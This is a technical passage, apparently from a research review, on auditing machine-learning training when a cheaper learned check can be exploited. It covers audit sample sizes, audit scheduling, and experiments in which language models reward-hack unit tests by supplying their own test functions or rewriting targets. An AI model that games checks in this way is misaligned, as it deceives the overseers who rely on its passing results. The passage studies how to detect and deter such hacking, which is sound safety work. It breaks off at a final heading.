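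Financial auditors have a similar problem. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates what fraction of a company's reported money is misstated. A machine-learning system scores each transaction, but its accuracy is uncertain because it was trained on data from other companies or earlier years. The paper shows that auditors would ideally pick transactions with probability proportional to the misstated amount. Every weighted result would then be the same, so the estimate would have no sampling error.

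Nobody knows the misstated amounts in advance, but a good score can stand in for them. In simulations where the scores were within 10% of the truth, sampling by score and transaction size needed fewer audits than sampling by size alone. Sampling by score is risky if the score might be badly wrong, because a misstated transaction with a score near zero would rarely be picked.

When the quality of the scores is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues sample transactions by size and use the scores only to adjust the estimate. The auditor knows every transaction's score, and so can tell whether a sampled transaction's score is unusually high or low. The adjustment is proportional to how unusual the score is. Its strength also depends on how well the scores have matched earlier audit results, so it shrinks towards zero if the scores are uninformative. This suits a learned check that an optimiser may be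 exploiting, because bad scores make the estimate less precise but not invalid.

### Noticing, estimating and certifying

To detect that exploitation has begun, an auditor needs to check recent items, preferably oversampling those with high scores, and compare the share that are hacked with a baseline. The results are comparable only if the auditor chooses items the same way each time.

Estimating how much exploitation there is usually takes more audits than detecting it, and the audits must be sampled from all accepted outputs with known selection probabilities. If 2% of accepted outputs are hacked, 149 audits chosen uniformly at random will probably catch at least one, but estimating the share to within one percentage point takes about 750.

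To certify a final policy, the auditor samples from it after all changes have stopped. Showing with 95% confidence that its hacked share is below 1% takes 299 audits with no errors. A policy whose true hacked share is 0.2% has only a 55% chance of passing this test. Planning for 473 audits and allowing one error gives the same confidence and raises that policy's chance of passing to 76%. The auditor must choose between these plans beforehand, since choosing after seeing an error would weaken the guarantee.

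### Looking at the results as they arrive

Auditors usually want to look at the results during training and stop as soon as they are clear, but ordinary statistical tests are valid for only one look. If an auditor tests ten separate batches, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives a new interval after each audit, and the probability that every interval contains the true value is at least, say, 95%. The auditor can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. Shekhar and colleagues stop when the interval is narrow enough.

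They construct the intervals from imaginary bets. For each possible value of the quantity, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units at fair odds is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches 20, the auditor rules out that value with 95% confidence.

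To test whether the hacked share exceeds 1%, for example, the gambler might bet that it is 5%. Each error then multiplies the money by 5 (5% divided by 1%), and each clean audit multiplies it by 95/99, or about 0.96. If the true share is 1%, the average multiplier is exactly 1. Three errors in the first 47 audits are enough to raise the alarm. If the true share is 5%, the alarm takes 73 to 112 audits on average.

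A bet in the other direction can certify that the hacked share is low. If the gambler bets on a share of 0.2% against 1%, each clean audit multiplies the money by about 1.008 and each error divides it by 5. Certification then takes 373 clean audits instead of 299, but an error adds about 200 audits rather than ending the attempt.

Election officials can use the same approach to check ballots until they have enough evidence for the reported winner. *RiLACS* (2021) uses the reported vote totals to choose the bets and stops significantly earlier than previous methods. If the totals are wrong, the audit may take longer, but its error guarantee still holds.

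The alarm remains valid when the policy changes during training, because the gambler cannot expect to gain as long as the current hacked share is at most 1%. But the alarm becomes slow to react, since after 100 clean audits the gambler has only 0.016 units left and needs at least five errors to reach 20. Auditors can instead start a new test at each checkpoint and divide the 5% among the tests. With ten tests at 0.5% each, the threshold rises from 20 to 200.

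### Stopping when the scores diverge

When both checks give scores, an auditor can subtract the exact score from the learned score for each audited item and track the average gap. If every accepted item scores 1 on the learned check and either 1 or 0 on the exact check, the average gap is the share of accepted items that are hacked.

A gap at the start of training is not a sign of exploitation, as Arunkumar and colleagues found with their over-generous language-model judge. A stopping rule should therefore pause training when the lower confidence limit on the increase in the gap exceeds a tolerance set in advance. Small increases take many audits to detect. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 between items, 288 audits at each of two checkpoints give the increase a standard error of 0.025, so an increase of 0.05 is barely distinguishable from chance.

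The exact scores matter too, because true quality can improve while the gap widens. Training should clearly stop when the gap is widening and the exact score is falling. Going back to the checkpoint with the best exact score is then natural, but selecting on that score creates a new optimizer's curse. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each average exact score has a standard error of 0.02, the checkpoint with the highest average will seem about 0.03 better than it is.

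### Why audits wear out

Once audit results decide which version survives, the search also optimises against the audits. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large this effect can be. Held-out data plays the role of the audits in its experiment, which has no learned safety check.

One experiment used 10,000 training points and 10,000 held-out points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. An imaginary analyst kept the attributes that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by more than one standard deviation in each. About 500 attributes pass this test by chance. The analyst combined 500 of them into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate when tested on the same held-out data but was no better than chance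 on new data.

No single attribute causes much of this error. The attributes that pass have an average correlation of only about 0.015 with the label in the held-out data, but 500 such correlations in the chosen directions are enough to produce 63% accuracy. An optimiser that tries hundreds of small changes and keeps those that do well on a fixed audit set can accumulate error in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues reduce the problem by revealing less about the held-out data. Their method, Thresholdout, compares the average on the training data with the average on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average with some noise and counts an alarm. After a fixed number of alarms, it stops answering. A one-sided version raises an alarm only when the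 training estimate is too favourable. The proof also holds if the estimate comes from a source other than training data, such as a learned check.

Thresholdout can answer a huge number of questions if few of them cause alarms. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses Thresholdout can handle grows only with the square of the sample size. An optimiser that keeps finding the check's errors would reach this limit quickly.

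The constants in the proof also make its guarantee impractical for expensive audits. For 100 questions, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one alarm, the theorem requires about 1.4 million held-out points. Dwork and colleagues used less cautious settings in their experiment, and the method still prevented overfitting.

A simpler version reveals only whether each candidate passes. Suppose an optimiser has seen 20 such verdicts, at most two of them failures. Only 211 sequences of verdicts are possible, and each can lead to a different final candidate. The chance that the final candidate passes by luck is therefore at most 211 times the chance for a candidate chosen in advance. Keeping that chance at 5% requires about 2.8 times as many test cases as a candidate chosen in advance would need.

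In many systems there is little reason to reuse test cases. A new policy gives new answers, and someone has to check these exactly even if the prompts are old. If prompts are plentiful, using new ones adds almost no work. Reuse is more tempting when cases are scarce, as with hidden tests or scenarios written by experts.

*Dataset decay and the problem of sequential analyses on open datasets* notes concerns that entrants in machine-learning competitions overfit the held-out data by reusing it, but also that other researchers doubt this generally happens. It adds that correcting for reuse requires knowing how many tests people have already run. An automated search can easily record that number, but it can also run far more tests than human competitors do.

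### Fresh audits for the final policy

*Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) builds new audits into a training loop for robot controllers. One controller balances a pole on a moving cart, and another flies a small drone. The check that needs less compute is a finite list of simulated scenarios rather than a learned model, and verification uses the same simulator on new random scenarios.

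Training continues until the controller passes every scenario on the list. Verification then tests it on other scenarios. Any failures go on the list, training resumes, and the next verification starts from zero, because the earlier successes came from an earlier version of the controller. The guarantee applies only to the final controller, which has passed a complete verification phase. With 99% confidence, that controller breaks a limit or falls short of its promised performance in at most 1% of scenarios. With a fixed sample size, this guarantee would take 459 scenarios without a failure.

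Verification found safety violations that were not obvious from the training rewards. Four controllers trained with standard reinforcement-learning methods converged to similar rewards on each task. Even in the smaller of two sets of starting conditions, they broke a safety limit in 2.6% to 13.7% of cart scenarios and 5.3% to 47.6% of drone scenarios.

Starting from zero prevents old results from counting towards a new controller, but it does not account for repeated attempts. If each unsafe controller has a 1% chance of passing and the loop tries 50 of them, the chance that at least one passes is about 39%. Curcio and colleagues describe no correction for this. One solution is to divide the 1% among the attempts, which for 50 attempts raises the number of clean scenarios required from 459 to 848. If the number of attempts is unknown, attempt $k$ can get $1/(k(k+1))$ of the 1%, since these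 fractions never add up to more than one.

The guarantee also covers only scenarios like those in the sample. For example, two drone controllers passed verification in the first stage of training, which used a small range of starting conditions, but neither completed a course in a second, more detailed simulator.

Because of these limits, the auditor must hold back part of the verification budget until the optimiser has finished. Thind and colleagues held back simulator runs this way to certify their margins. The auditor reserves exact checks, and also unseen test cases if those are scarce, but not stored outputs, since those would come from an outdated policy.

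If the final policy fails and its developers use the results to improve it, they can't reuse that part of the reserve. To allow for a second attempt and keep 95% confidence overall, they need to test each attempt at 97.5%. Showing that the hacked share is below 1% then takes 368 clean audits per attempt instead of 299, so the reserve has to cover 736 audits.

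## Choosing the budget when exact checks are expensive

The sample-size formulas for spot checks start from a chosen level of certainty, such as a 95% chance of catching an error. When each exact check is expensive, someone has to decide how much certainty is worth the expense. The three calculations below illustrate ways to decide. They use simple assumptions and mostly invented numbers, so they show which quantities matter but can't set the budget for a real system.

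### How often to audit a running system

For illustration, suppose a system ships $m$ items per step, such as a day. In each step, a new exploit begins with probability $h$. While it lasts, a share $s$ of the items are accepted errors, each of which costs $L$. An auditor checks $k$ random items per step at a cost of $c$ each. Suppose also that the system ships no accepted errors at other times, and that the first error an audit finds ends the exploit at once.

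The audits find $ks$ errors per step on average, so finding the exploit takes about $1/(ks)$ steps. The exploit does $smL$ of damage per step, so the expected loss is

$$smL \times \frac{1}{ks} = \frac{mL}{k} .$$

The share $s$ cancels because a rarer exploit takes longer to find but does less harm per step. The average cost per step is then $ck + hmL/k$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the square-root rule:

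$$k = \sqrt{\frac{hmL}{c}} .$$

With $h = 0.001$, $m = 10{,}000$, $L = 5$ and $c = 2$, the best number is 5 audits per step:

| Audits per step | Cost of audits | Expected loss from exploits | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |

The total changes slowly near the optimum. Someone who overestimates $h$ by a factor of four runs twice the optimal number of audits, but the total rises by only a quarter. This helps because nobody is likely to know $h$ accurately. The optimal number of audits also grows with the square root of the number of items, so a system with 100 times as many items needs only ten times as many audits.

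If the system always ships a few accepted errors, one error is not enough to reveal an exploit. An auditor who waits for three should run $\sqrt3$ times as many audits, or about 8.7 per step instead of 5. User reports reduce the number of audits needed. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies machines whose failures eventually become visible without an inspection. In the audit example, if users report one accepted error in 5,000, the best number of audits per step falls from 5 to 3. If they report one in 2,000, random audits are no longer worth running.

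### Inspection scheduling

Reliability engineers have studied a similar problem since the 1960s. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) describes the best-known model, which Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published in 1963. In this model, a machine fails at a random time, and nobody notices until the next inspection. Each inspection costs $c_1$, and each hour of undetected failure costs $c_2$.

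If the failure rate $\lambda$ is constant and inspections are $T$ hours apart, a failure goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ hours on average. The cost per hour is roughly $c_1/T + \lambda c_2 T/2$, which is lowest at

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c_1}{\lambda c_2}} .$$

*Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the book *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, also gives the exact condition, $e^{\lambda T} - (1+\lambda T) = \lambda c_1/c_2$. If an inspection costs 10, an hour of failure costs 1 and the machine fails once in 1,000 hours on average, the approximation gives 141 hours and the exact condition gives 138. According to the chapter, the same formula gives the best order size in inventory control, where a firm balances the cost of placing orders against the cost of holding stock.

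The audit rule lacks the factor of 2 because a random audit may miss an active exploit. Inspecting a failed machine always reveals the failure, so the average delay before detection is half the interval between inspections. A random audit reveals an exploit only if it picks an accepted error, and the average delay is the full average gap between such picks.

The failure rate can also change with time. Barlow and colleagues' method then finds the inspection times by trial and error. A simpler method, from *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, treats inspections as a continuous flow with a rate of

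$$n(t) = \sqrt{\frac{c_2\,\lambda(t)}{2c_1}} .$$

If a change to training makes new exploits four times as likely, the auditor should therefore audit twice as often. Kaio and Osaki tested their version of this method on a machine that becomes more likely to fail as it ages. The method's expected cost was 95.5, compared with 95.1 for the best schedule, so they recommend whichever method is easiest to use.

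Estimating the inputs is harder, because a check may miss more errors as the model improves. *Checking the Checkers* reports a check that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. An estimate of $h$ or $L$ from early in training may therefore be much too low later. *Optimum Checking Schedules* also derives a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when the failure probability is unknown.

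Exact checks can miss failures too. If each inspection independently misses a failure with probability $b$, Kaio and Osaki's formula makes inspections $\sqrt{(1+b)/(1-b)}$ times as frequent. With a 20% miss rate, a machine needs 22% more inspections, and the audit example needs 12% more. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for inspections that take time and can miss failures.

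### Where the square-root rule fails

The rule assumes that an exploit ends as soon as an audit finds it. Suppose instead that the repair takes 50 steps and the exploit affects 2% of items. The system ships 200 accepted errors per step during the repair, which adds 50,000 to the 10,000 already lost. This raises the average total cost per step from 20 to 70. More audits cannot reduce the extra loss, so the best number of audits is still 5. Money for extra audits would be better spent on a faster repair or a way to switch the system off.

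A slow repair allows more damage when the exploit spreads. If the exploit's share of items doubles every ten steps, it grows from 2% to 64% over those 50 steps. With an immediate repair, spreading alone makes little difference, because each accepted error has the same chance $k/m$ of an audit. About $m/k = 2{,}000$ errors therefore ship before an audit finds one, however fast they accumulate. Even with an immediate repair, the formula underestimates the damage if the exploit affects a large share of items and audit results arrive only at the end of a step. For example, an exploit that affects half of all items does 25,000 of damage in its first step.

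Some errors also keep doing harm after they ship, as when other programmers build on faulty code. If each error costs $L'$ for every step until an audit finds the exploit, and the auditor can then fix all of them, the expected loss is $mL'/(k^2 s)$. The best number of audits becomes

$$k = \left(\frac{2hmL'}{cs}\right)^{1/3} .$$

The share $s$ no longer cancels, and rarer exploits now require more audits. With $L' = 0.5$ and the other values as before, the best number is about 6 audits per step for an exploit that affects 2% of items and 17 for one that affects 0.1%.

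The rule fails most seriously when harm is irreversible. In the example, about 2,000 accepted errors ship during a typical exploit, which is tolerable if each causes a loss of 5 but not if one of them could cause a disaster.

The calculation also omits that developers can use the results of exact checks to improve the learned check. *Online Surrogate Repair* (Feng, Torr and Andreis, 2026) reports a 200-round search on each of 20 artificial design problems, guided by a learned model of quality rather than safety. Without exact evaluations during the search, the chosen design fell short of the best by an average of 14.3% of the range of outcomes. Using 32 exact evaluations to improve the model before the search reduced the shortfall to 9.8%, and spreading them through the search reduced it to 5.5%. Audits that improve the check may lower $h$, so they are worth more than the square-root rule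 implies.

### Dividing money between cheap and exact checks

The second example estimates a violation rate, the share of a system's outputs that violate some limit. Let $H$ be 1 if the exact check finds a violation in an item and 0 if it does not, and let $G$ be the verdict of a cheap check, such as a language-model judge. If the sample contains only items that a check accepted, that check's verdict is the same for all of them and so is no use for the estimate. The estimate then needs that check's numerical score or a second cheap check.

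Suppose someone runs the cheap check on $N$ random items and both checks on $n$ others. The estimate is the average of $G$ over the first group plus the average of $H - G$ over the second. The second average corrects the cheap check's bias, so the estimate is right on average however inaccurate the cheap check is. Its variance is

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n} ,$$

where $\sigma_G^2$ is the variance of $G$ and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference $H - G$.

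Let $c_G$ be the cost of a cheap check and $c_H$ the cost of running both checks on an item. With the best split of a fixed budget, an extra unit of money reduces the variance equally in either group:

$$\frac{\sigma_G^2}{c_G N^2} = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{c_H n^2}
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\frac{n}{N} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_D^2\,c_G}{\sigma_G^2\,c_H}} .$$

For example, suppose 10% of outputs are violations, and the cheap check flags 80% of violations and 2% of acceptable items. A cheap check costs 0.02 and an exact check costs 2. The variances are then 0.088 for $G$ and 0.038 for the difference, so the ratio of exact to cheap checks is about 0.066, or one exact check for every 15 cheap ones. A budget of 1,000 pays for about 6,600 cheap checks and 434 exact ones, which gives an estimate with a standard error of 1.00 percentage point. Spending the whole budget on 500 exact checks gives a standard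 error of 1.34 points. Reducing that to 1.00 point with exact checks alone would cost almost 1,800.

Survey statisticians call this kind of design double sampling. A more recent relative is prediction-powered inference, which combines a few trusted observations with many predictions from a machine-learning model. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out how much of each to buy. They run the cheap check on every sampled item and add the exact check with probability $p$. If $\text{MSE}$ is the average of $(H-G)^2$, the best constant probability is

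$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_G}{c_H}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\mathrm{Var}(H) - \text{MSE}}} .$$

This applies only if the MSE is below $c_H/(c_H + c_G)$ times the variance of $H$. Otherwise, exact checks alone are better. In the example, $p$ is 8.5%.

They also derive a rule for using exact checks where the cheap one is least reliable. The probability should be proportional to the square root of the expected squared error for that kind of item, and the auditor should always check the most uncertain items exactly. Suppose the two checks disagree on 1% of items in an easy group, which makes up nine tenths of the total, and on 29% of the rest. The average disagreement is the same as before, but the auditor now checks 4.4% of the easy items and 24% of the hard ones. The same budget of 1,000 then gives the following results:

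| Design | Standard error of the violation rate |
|---|---|
| Exact checks only | 1.34 points |
| Separate groups, best split | 1.00 |
| Exact checks on a random 8.5% of items | 0.97 |
| More exact checks on hard items | 0.75 |

The last design requires knowing where the learned check makes mistakes. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that this is difficult at the start, when there are few exact results, and that existing language-model judges give imperfect uncertainty estimates. Exploitation of the check makes this harder because it can increase errors among items that seem easy. The estimate is still right on average, but each mistake found in the easy group counts as about 23 items, so the result becomes much noisier.

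A cheap check also helps less when violations are rare. If only 1% of outputs are violations and the cheap check is as accurate as before, the two checks disagree on 2.2% of items. The difference $H-G$ then varies more than $H$ does, so using the cheap check in this way makes the estimate worse. Giving it less weight can still help slightly. Multiplying $G$ by 0.29 before averaging reduces the budget needed by about 14% compared with exact checks alone. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) generalises this kind of estimator to several cheap checks with different costs.

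*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for exact labels that calibrate a language-model judge. Under this rule, the split is right when the share of the variance that comes from the limited number of exact labels equals the share of money spent on them. If the variance share is larger, the evaluator should buy more exact labels. In the example above, both shares are 87%. In the paper's experiment, 5% of items had exact labels, whereas the rule recommended about 17%. The 5% design still ranked systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using only exact labels, so a simple ranking may need fewer exact labels than the best split for estimating a rate provides.

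The same paper recommends a higher ratio of exact to cheap checks when one calibration serves several policies. With four policies, the ratio doubles. Sharing a calibration is risky if one of the policies has learned to exploit the judge, because a calibration based on the others would not correct the judge's errors on that policy.

### How much auditing discourages exploitation

In the third illustration, audits affect what the system earns. A passing answer earns a reward of $a$, an honest failure earns $b$, and an error that an audit catches earns $c'$. An audit checks each passing answer with probability $p$ and always recognises an error. An accepted error then earns $(1-p)a + pc'$ on average, which is less than an honest failure earns only if

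$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c'} .$$

Li and colleagues used $a = 3.5$, $b = 0.5$ and, for a caught hack, $c' = -2.5$ in their programming environment. In their second environment, an arithmetic puzzle, the three rewards were 1.2, 0.2 and $-0.8$. The threshold is 50% in both environments because they set the penalty at $2b - a$, which is as far below an honest failure as a pass is above it. Their audit budgets were 33% and 28% of passing answers, respectively.

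Treating a caught error as an ordinary failure, with $c' = b$, raises the threshold to 100%. Exploitation then never yields a lower reward than honest failure, even if every answer is audited. A harsher penalty lowers the threshold. In the programming environment, $c' = -26.5$ would reduce it to 10%.

Economists analyse similar problems as costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers an asset whose output only the owner knows, unless someone pays to verify it. Under certain assumptions, the best contract is ordinary debt, where the lender verifies the output only if the owner does not repay, because the owner would gain by falsely claiming a bad result. With a learned check, the false result that benefits the optimiser is a pass, so an auditor examines passing answers instead.

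Townsend showed that the lender can do better by verifying defaults at random than by verifying every one. *Stochastic costly state verification and dynamic contracts* finds that the best verification probabilities are below 1 if the lender can commit to them in advance.

Game theorists use inspection games to model what happens without such a commitment. Suppose an audit costs $2 and saves $5 if it catches an error. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 40% of the answers are wrong. If fewer are wrong, the auditor stops auditing, and cheating becomes profitable again. In equilibrium, the auditor audits at the rate that makes cheating and honesty equally profitable, and the other player cheats 40% of the time. A harsher penalty lowers the audit rate but leaves the cheating rate at 40%. An auditor who commits to a rate slightly above the equilibrium rate can prevent cheating altogether,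 and software that audits at a fixed rate makes this commitment easy.

### Why a trained policy is not a strategic agent

These models assume that the other player knows the audit rate and chooses the most profitable action. A policy in training need not know the rate, and the rewards of sampled answers change it gradually. Under group-relative training, each answer also competes with the rest of its group instead of with honest failure alone. If the other answers in a group earn $\mu$ on average, training discourages an accepted error when

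$$p > \frac{a-\mu}{a-c'} ,$$

leaving aside the division by the group's standard deviation. When half of the others are correct and half are honest failures, $\mu$ is 2 in Li and colleagues' programming environment, and the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. Audits therefore work better on problems that the policy can often solve honestly.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the number of passes matter as well. In a group of 16 well-formed answers, an uncaught hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer to pass, 0.97 if eight pass, and zero if all of them pass. A single threshold cannot describe all these cases. In the experiments, audits targeted at groups with few passes stopped hacking at budgets where random audits did not.

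Increasing an already large penalty also has little further effect. Li and colleagues prove that the normalised advantage of one answer among 16 cannot fall below $-3.75$, however severe its penalty. As the penalty grows, the other 15 answers, including any hacks that the audit did not select, approach an advantage of $+0.25$. A penalty that would deter a strategic agent can therefore reinforce uncaught errors in a trained policy.

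*Verifier Errors in RLVR* replaces the threshold with a condition on the training update. Its correction pushes down the probability of errors that audits have found, but removes any part of the push that would slow the growth of acceptance. The hacked share falls only while this correction outweighs the pressure towards errors from the check's own rewards. If $D$ is the most that this pressure can be, $\lambda$ is the weight of the correction and $\kappa$ measures how effectively it changes the policy, the hacked share satisfies

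$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\big(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\big) .$$

With $D = 0.4$ and $\lambda\kappa = 2$, a hacked share of 30% falls towards a limit of at most 5%, and doubling $\lambda$ halves that limit. This bound allows some errors to remain for as long as the pressure continues, whereas a strategic agent would stop cheating once the audit rate passed the threshold. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every error the policy makes, but partial audits can be enough if reducing the audited errors also reduces the others.

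### Minimising average cost or capping the risk of disaster

Nakagawa (1980), in *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit*, considers a backup generator, such as a hospital's, that may fail unnoticed before a power cut. He calculates two inspection intervals. One minimises the expected cost, and the other is the longest that keeps the probability of a failed generator at the time of a power cut below a chosen limit.

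The two can differ greatly. In one of Nakagawa's examples, a check costs $3, having a failed generator during a power cut costs $150, power cuts come every 1,460 hours and the generator lasts 2,000 hours on average. If the failure rate is constant and repairs are ignored, the cheapest interval between checks is about 340 hours, and the generator would fail to start in about 8% of power cuts. Reducing that to 1% requires a check every 40 hours. It may also require faster repairs, because repairs in the example take 24 hours on average, so the generator would be under repair about 1.2% of the time even if someone checked it constantly.

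The same choice arises with a learned check. Return to the system that ships 10,000 items per step, and suppose that each accepted error has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster. With $k$ audits per step, each error also has a $k$ in 10,000 chance of an audit, so the probability that an exploit causes a disaster before an audit finds it is about

$$\frac{1}{1+k} .$$

Five audits per step leave a 17% chance of disaster per exploit. Reducing that to 1% takes 99 audits, which raises the budget per step from 10 to 198. About ten exploits would occur over 10,000 steps, so even with 99 audits per step the overall chance of disaster would be almost 10%. Reducing the overall chance to 1% takes about 1,000 audits per step, a tenth of all items.

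A cap on the risk is much more demanding than the square-root rule. Doubling the loss from each error raises the cost-minimising number of audits by 41%, whereas halving the permitted risk roughly doubles the number required. The two approaches can give the same answer if the disaster is assigned a cost. In this example, 99 audits per step also minimise the average cost if the disaster would cost about 20 million. If it would cost 1 million, the cost-minimising number is 23, which leaves a 4% risk per exploit.

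Minimising average cost makes sense when losses are frequent, modest and reversible. If nobody can agree on a price for the worst outcome, it is more honest to set the acceptable risk first and then find the cheapest way to meet it. Both approaches require an estimate of the chance that an accepted error causes a disaster. If that chance were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, keeping the risk to 1% per exploit would require auditing practically every item, and the exact check would then have to come before release.

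## Experiments with a limited number of exact checks

An auditor with a fixed number of exact checks still has to decide which items to check and how to use the results. In recent experiments, these decisions mattered as much as the number of checks. Some of the experiments train language models against tests that are easy to run, and others use a learned model to help search for good designs.

### Which answers to audit, and what a caught hack earns

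Li and colleagues used the two environments described earlier, where the inexact check is a unit test rather than a learned model. In LeetCode, a model with 4 billion parameters writes programs and can pass by supplying its own test function. In Countdown-Code, a model with 3 billion parameters has to combine given numbers to reach a target. It writes its expression and the target in a solution file, and the usual hack is to replace the target with the expression's value. Each run lasted 40 training steps and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its answers. The auditor could check 33% of passing answers in LeetCode and 28% in Countdown-Code.

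As the earlier example of 16 answers showed, group-relative training reinforces a hack most strongly when few answers in its group pass. If $k$ of the $K$ answers pass and the rest are well-formed failures, each pass has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}} .$$

In a group of 16 answers, a passing answer's advantage falls from 3.75 when it is the only pass to 0.56 when twelve answers pass. When few answers pass, the group's average reward is close to the reward for failure, so a passing answer scores well above average. If an audit reverses the advantage of each hack it finds, finding a hack changes the advantage almost seven times as much when the hack is the only pass as when twelve answers pass.

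Whether an audit reverses the advantage depends on the reward for a caught hack. Li and colleagues used the penalty described earlier, $2b-a$, where $a$ is the reward for a pass and $b$ the reward for a failure. They call it the reflected penalty. Suppose a LeetCode group contains four hacks and twelve failures, and the auditor checks all four passes:

| Reward for each hack | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
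|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no audit) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

Treating a caught hack as an ordinary failure only cancels the group's effect on training, whereas the reflected penalty reverses it. In a group like this one, any reward below 0.5 for a caught hack would also reverse the effect, because training divides by the group's standard deviation. A LeetCode run that used a reward of −0.25 also stopped the hacking. The exact value matters more when the group also contains correct answers or when training does not divide by the standard deviation.

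The threshold of one half derived earlier applies to random audits with this penalty. If a group contains only hacks and failures, auditing the whole group with probability $p$ multiplies the average push towards its hacks by $1-2p$. At the two budgets, 34% of the push remains in LeetCode and 44% in Countdown-Code. Correct answers in a group lower the threshold, so random audits might still have worked.

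Li and colleagues instead sort each batch's groups by their number of passes and audit whole groups, starting with the fewest passes. If the next group would exceed the budget, they audit it with a probability that makes the expected number of checks equal the budget. For example, suppose four groups have 1, 2, 5 and 12 passes. A budget of 33% of these 20 passes allows 6.6 checks. Auditing the first two groups takes three checks, which leaves 3.6. The third group would take five, so they audit it with probability 3.6/5, or 72%. They don't audit the group with 12 passes.

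Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on hacks among rules that audit whole groups, look only at the number of passes and use a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check is never worth more in a group with more passes. Real groups mix hacks with correct answers and may not satisfy this assumption exactly, so they also tested the order on stored batches. It was the best possible in 123 of 144 cases and very close to the best in the others.

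### Results in LeetCode

Three runs of each audit rule gave these results, with a single run for no audits:

| Audits | Hacks among all answers, last ten steps | Exact checks per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 0 |
| Random single answers | 45.6% to 55.8% | About 2,700 |
| Random groups | 36.3% to 51.7% | 2,451 to 2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0% to 0.2% | 1,314 to 1,385 |

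Low-pass audits removed the hacking within about ten steps. They used half as many checks because the budget is a fraction of passing answers, and fewer answers pass once the hacks disappear. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of low-pass audits found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% of audits in random groups.

The difference carried over to new problems. After training with random group audits, 49% to 62% of the models' answers to these problems were hacks, up from 15% before the 40 training steps. With low-pass audits, at most 0.3% were hacks.

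Accuracy on the new problems was about the same under both rules, because models that define their own tests often still write a correct program. In the last ten steps with random group audits, 84% to 95% of answers defined their own test function, including almost all the correct ones. These answers count as hacks only if the program is wrong. On the easiest third of another set of new problems, 98.6% of answers defined their own tests but only 1.9% were hacks. On the hardest third, the figures were 94.0% and 31.8%. An auditor who samples easy problems could therefore find few hacks in a model that attempts the exploit almost every time.

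### The size of the penalty and the budget

At every step, Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes to isolate the effect of the penalty. When a caught hack earned the same as a failure, 46.4% of late answers were hacks, no better than the 42.5% from auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty, only 0.04% were hacks. These were single runs, but the gap is very large.

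Without the penalty, hacking spread to groups in which most answers pass. The share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%, and groups with few passes then contained no more hacks than randomly chosen groups. Even auditing every passing answer was unreliable if a caught hack counted only as a failure. Three such runs ended with 1.4%, 8.4% and 21.1% hacks, whereas three runs with full auditing and the reflected penalty ended with none.

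Low-pass audits also need a minimum budget:

| Share of passes the auditor checks | Change to the method | Hacks, last ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 0.1% and 0.3% |
| 10% | None | 40.2% and 45.0% |
| 10% | Penalty of −11.5 instead of −2.5 | 7.9% |
| 10% | Corrections 3.1 times as large | 0.04% |

With the heavier penalty, hacking fell to 2.0% around the middle of the run, but it climbed to 10.2% in the last five steps and reached 44.9% within ten more steps when the run was continued. Normalisation limits how negative an answer's advantage can become, so raising the penalty soon stops helping. For the run in the last row, Li and colleagues enlarged the change to the advantages after normalisation, where this limit does not apply. That run used 456 checks, a third as many as low-pass audits at the 33% budget.

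It also matters when audits start. In one run, low-pass audits of 20% of passes started after 120 steps of unaudited training instead of 80, and 31% of late answers were still hacks. This was only one run, but there is good reason to start before an exploit takes over, because if all the answers in a group are hacks, they all earn the same reward with or without an audit, which gives group-relative training no signal.

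### Accuracy, and a conflict with unbiased estimation

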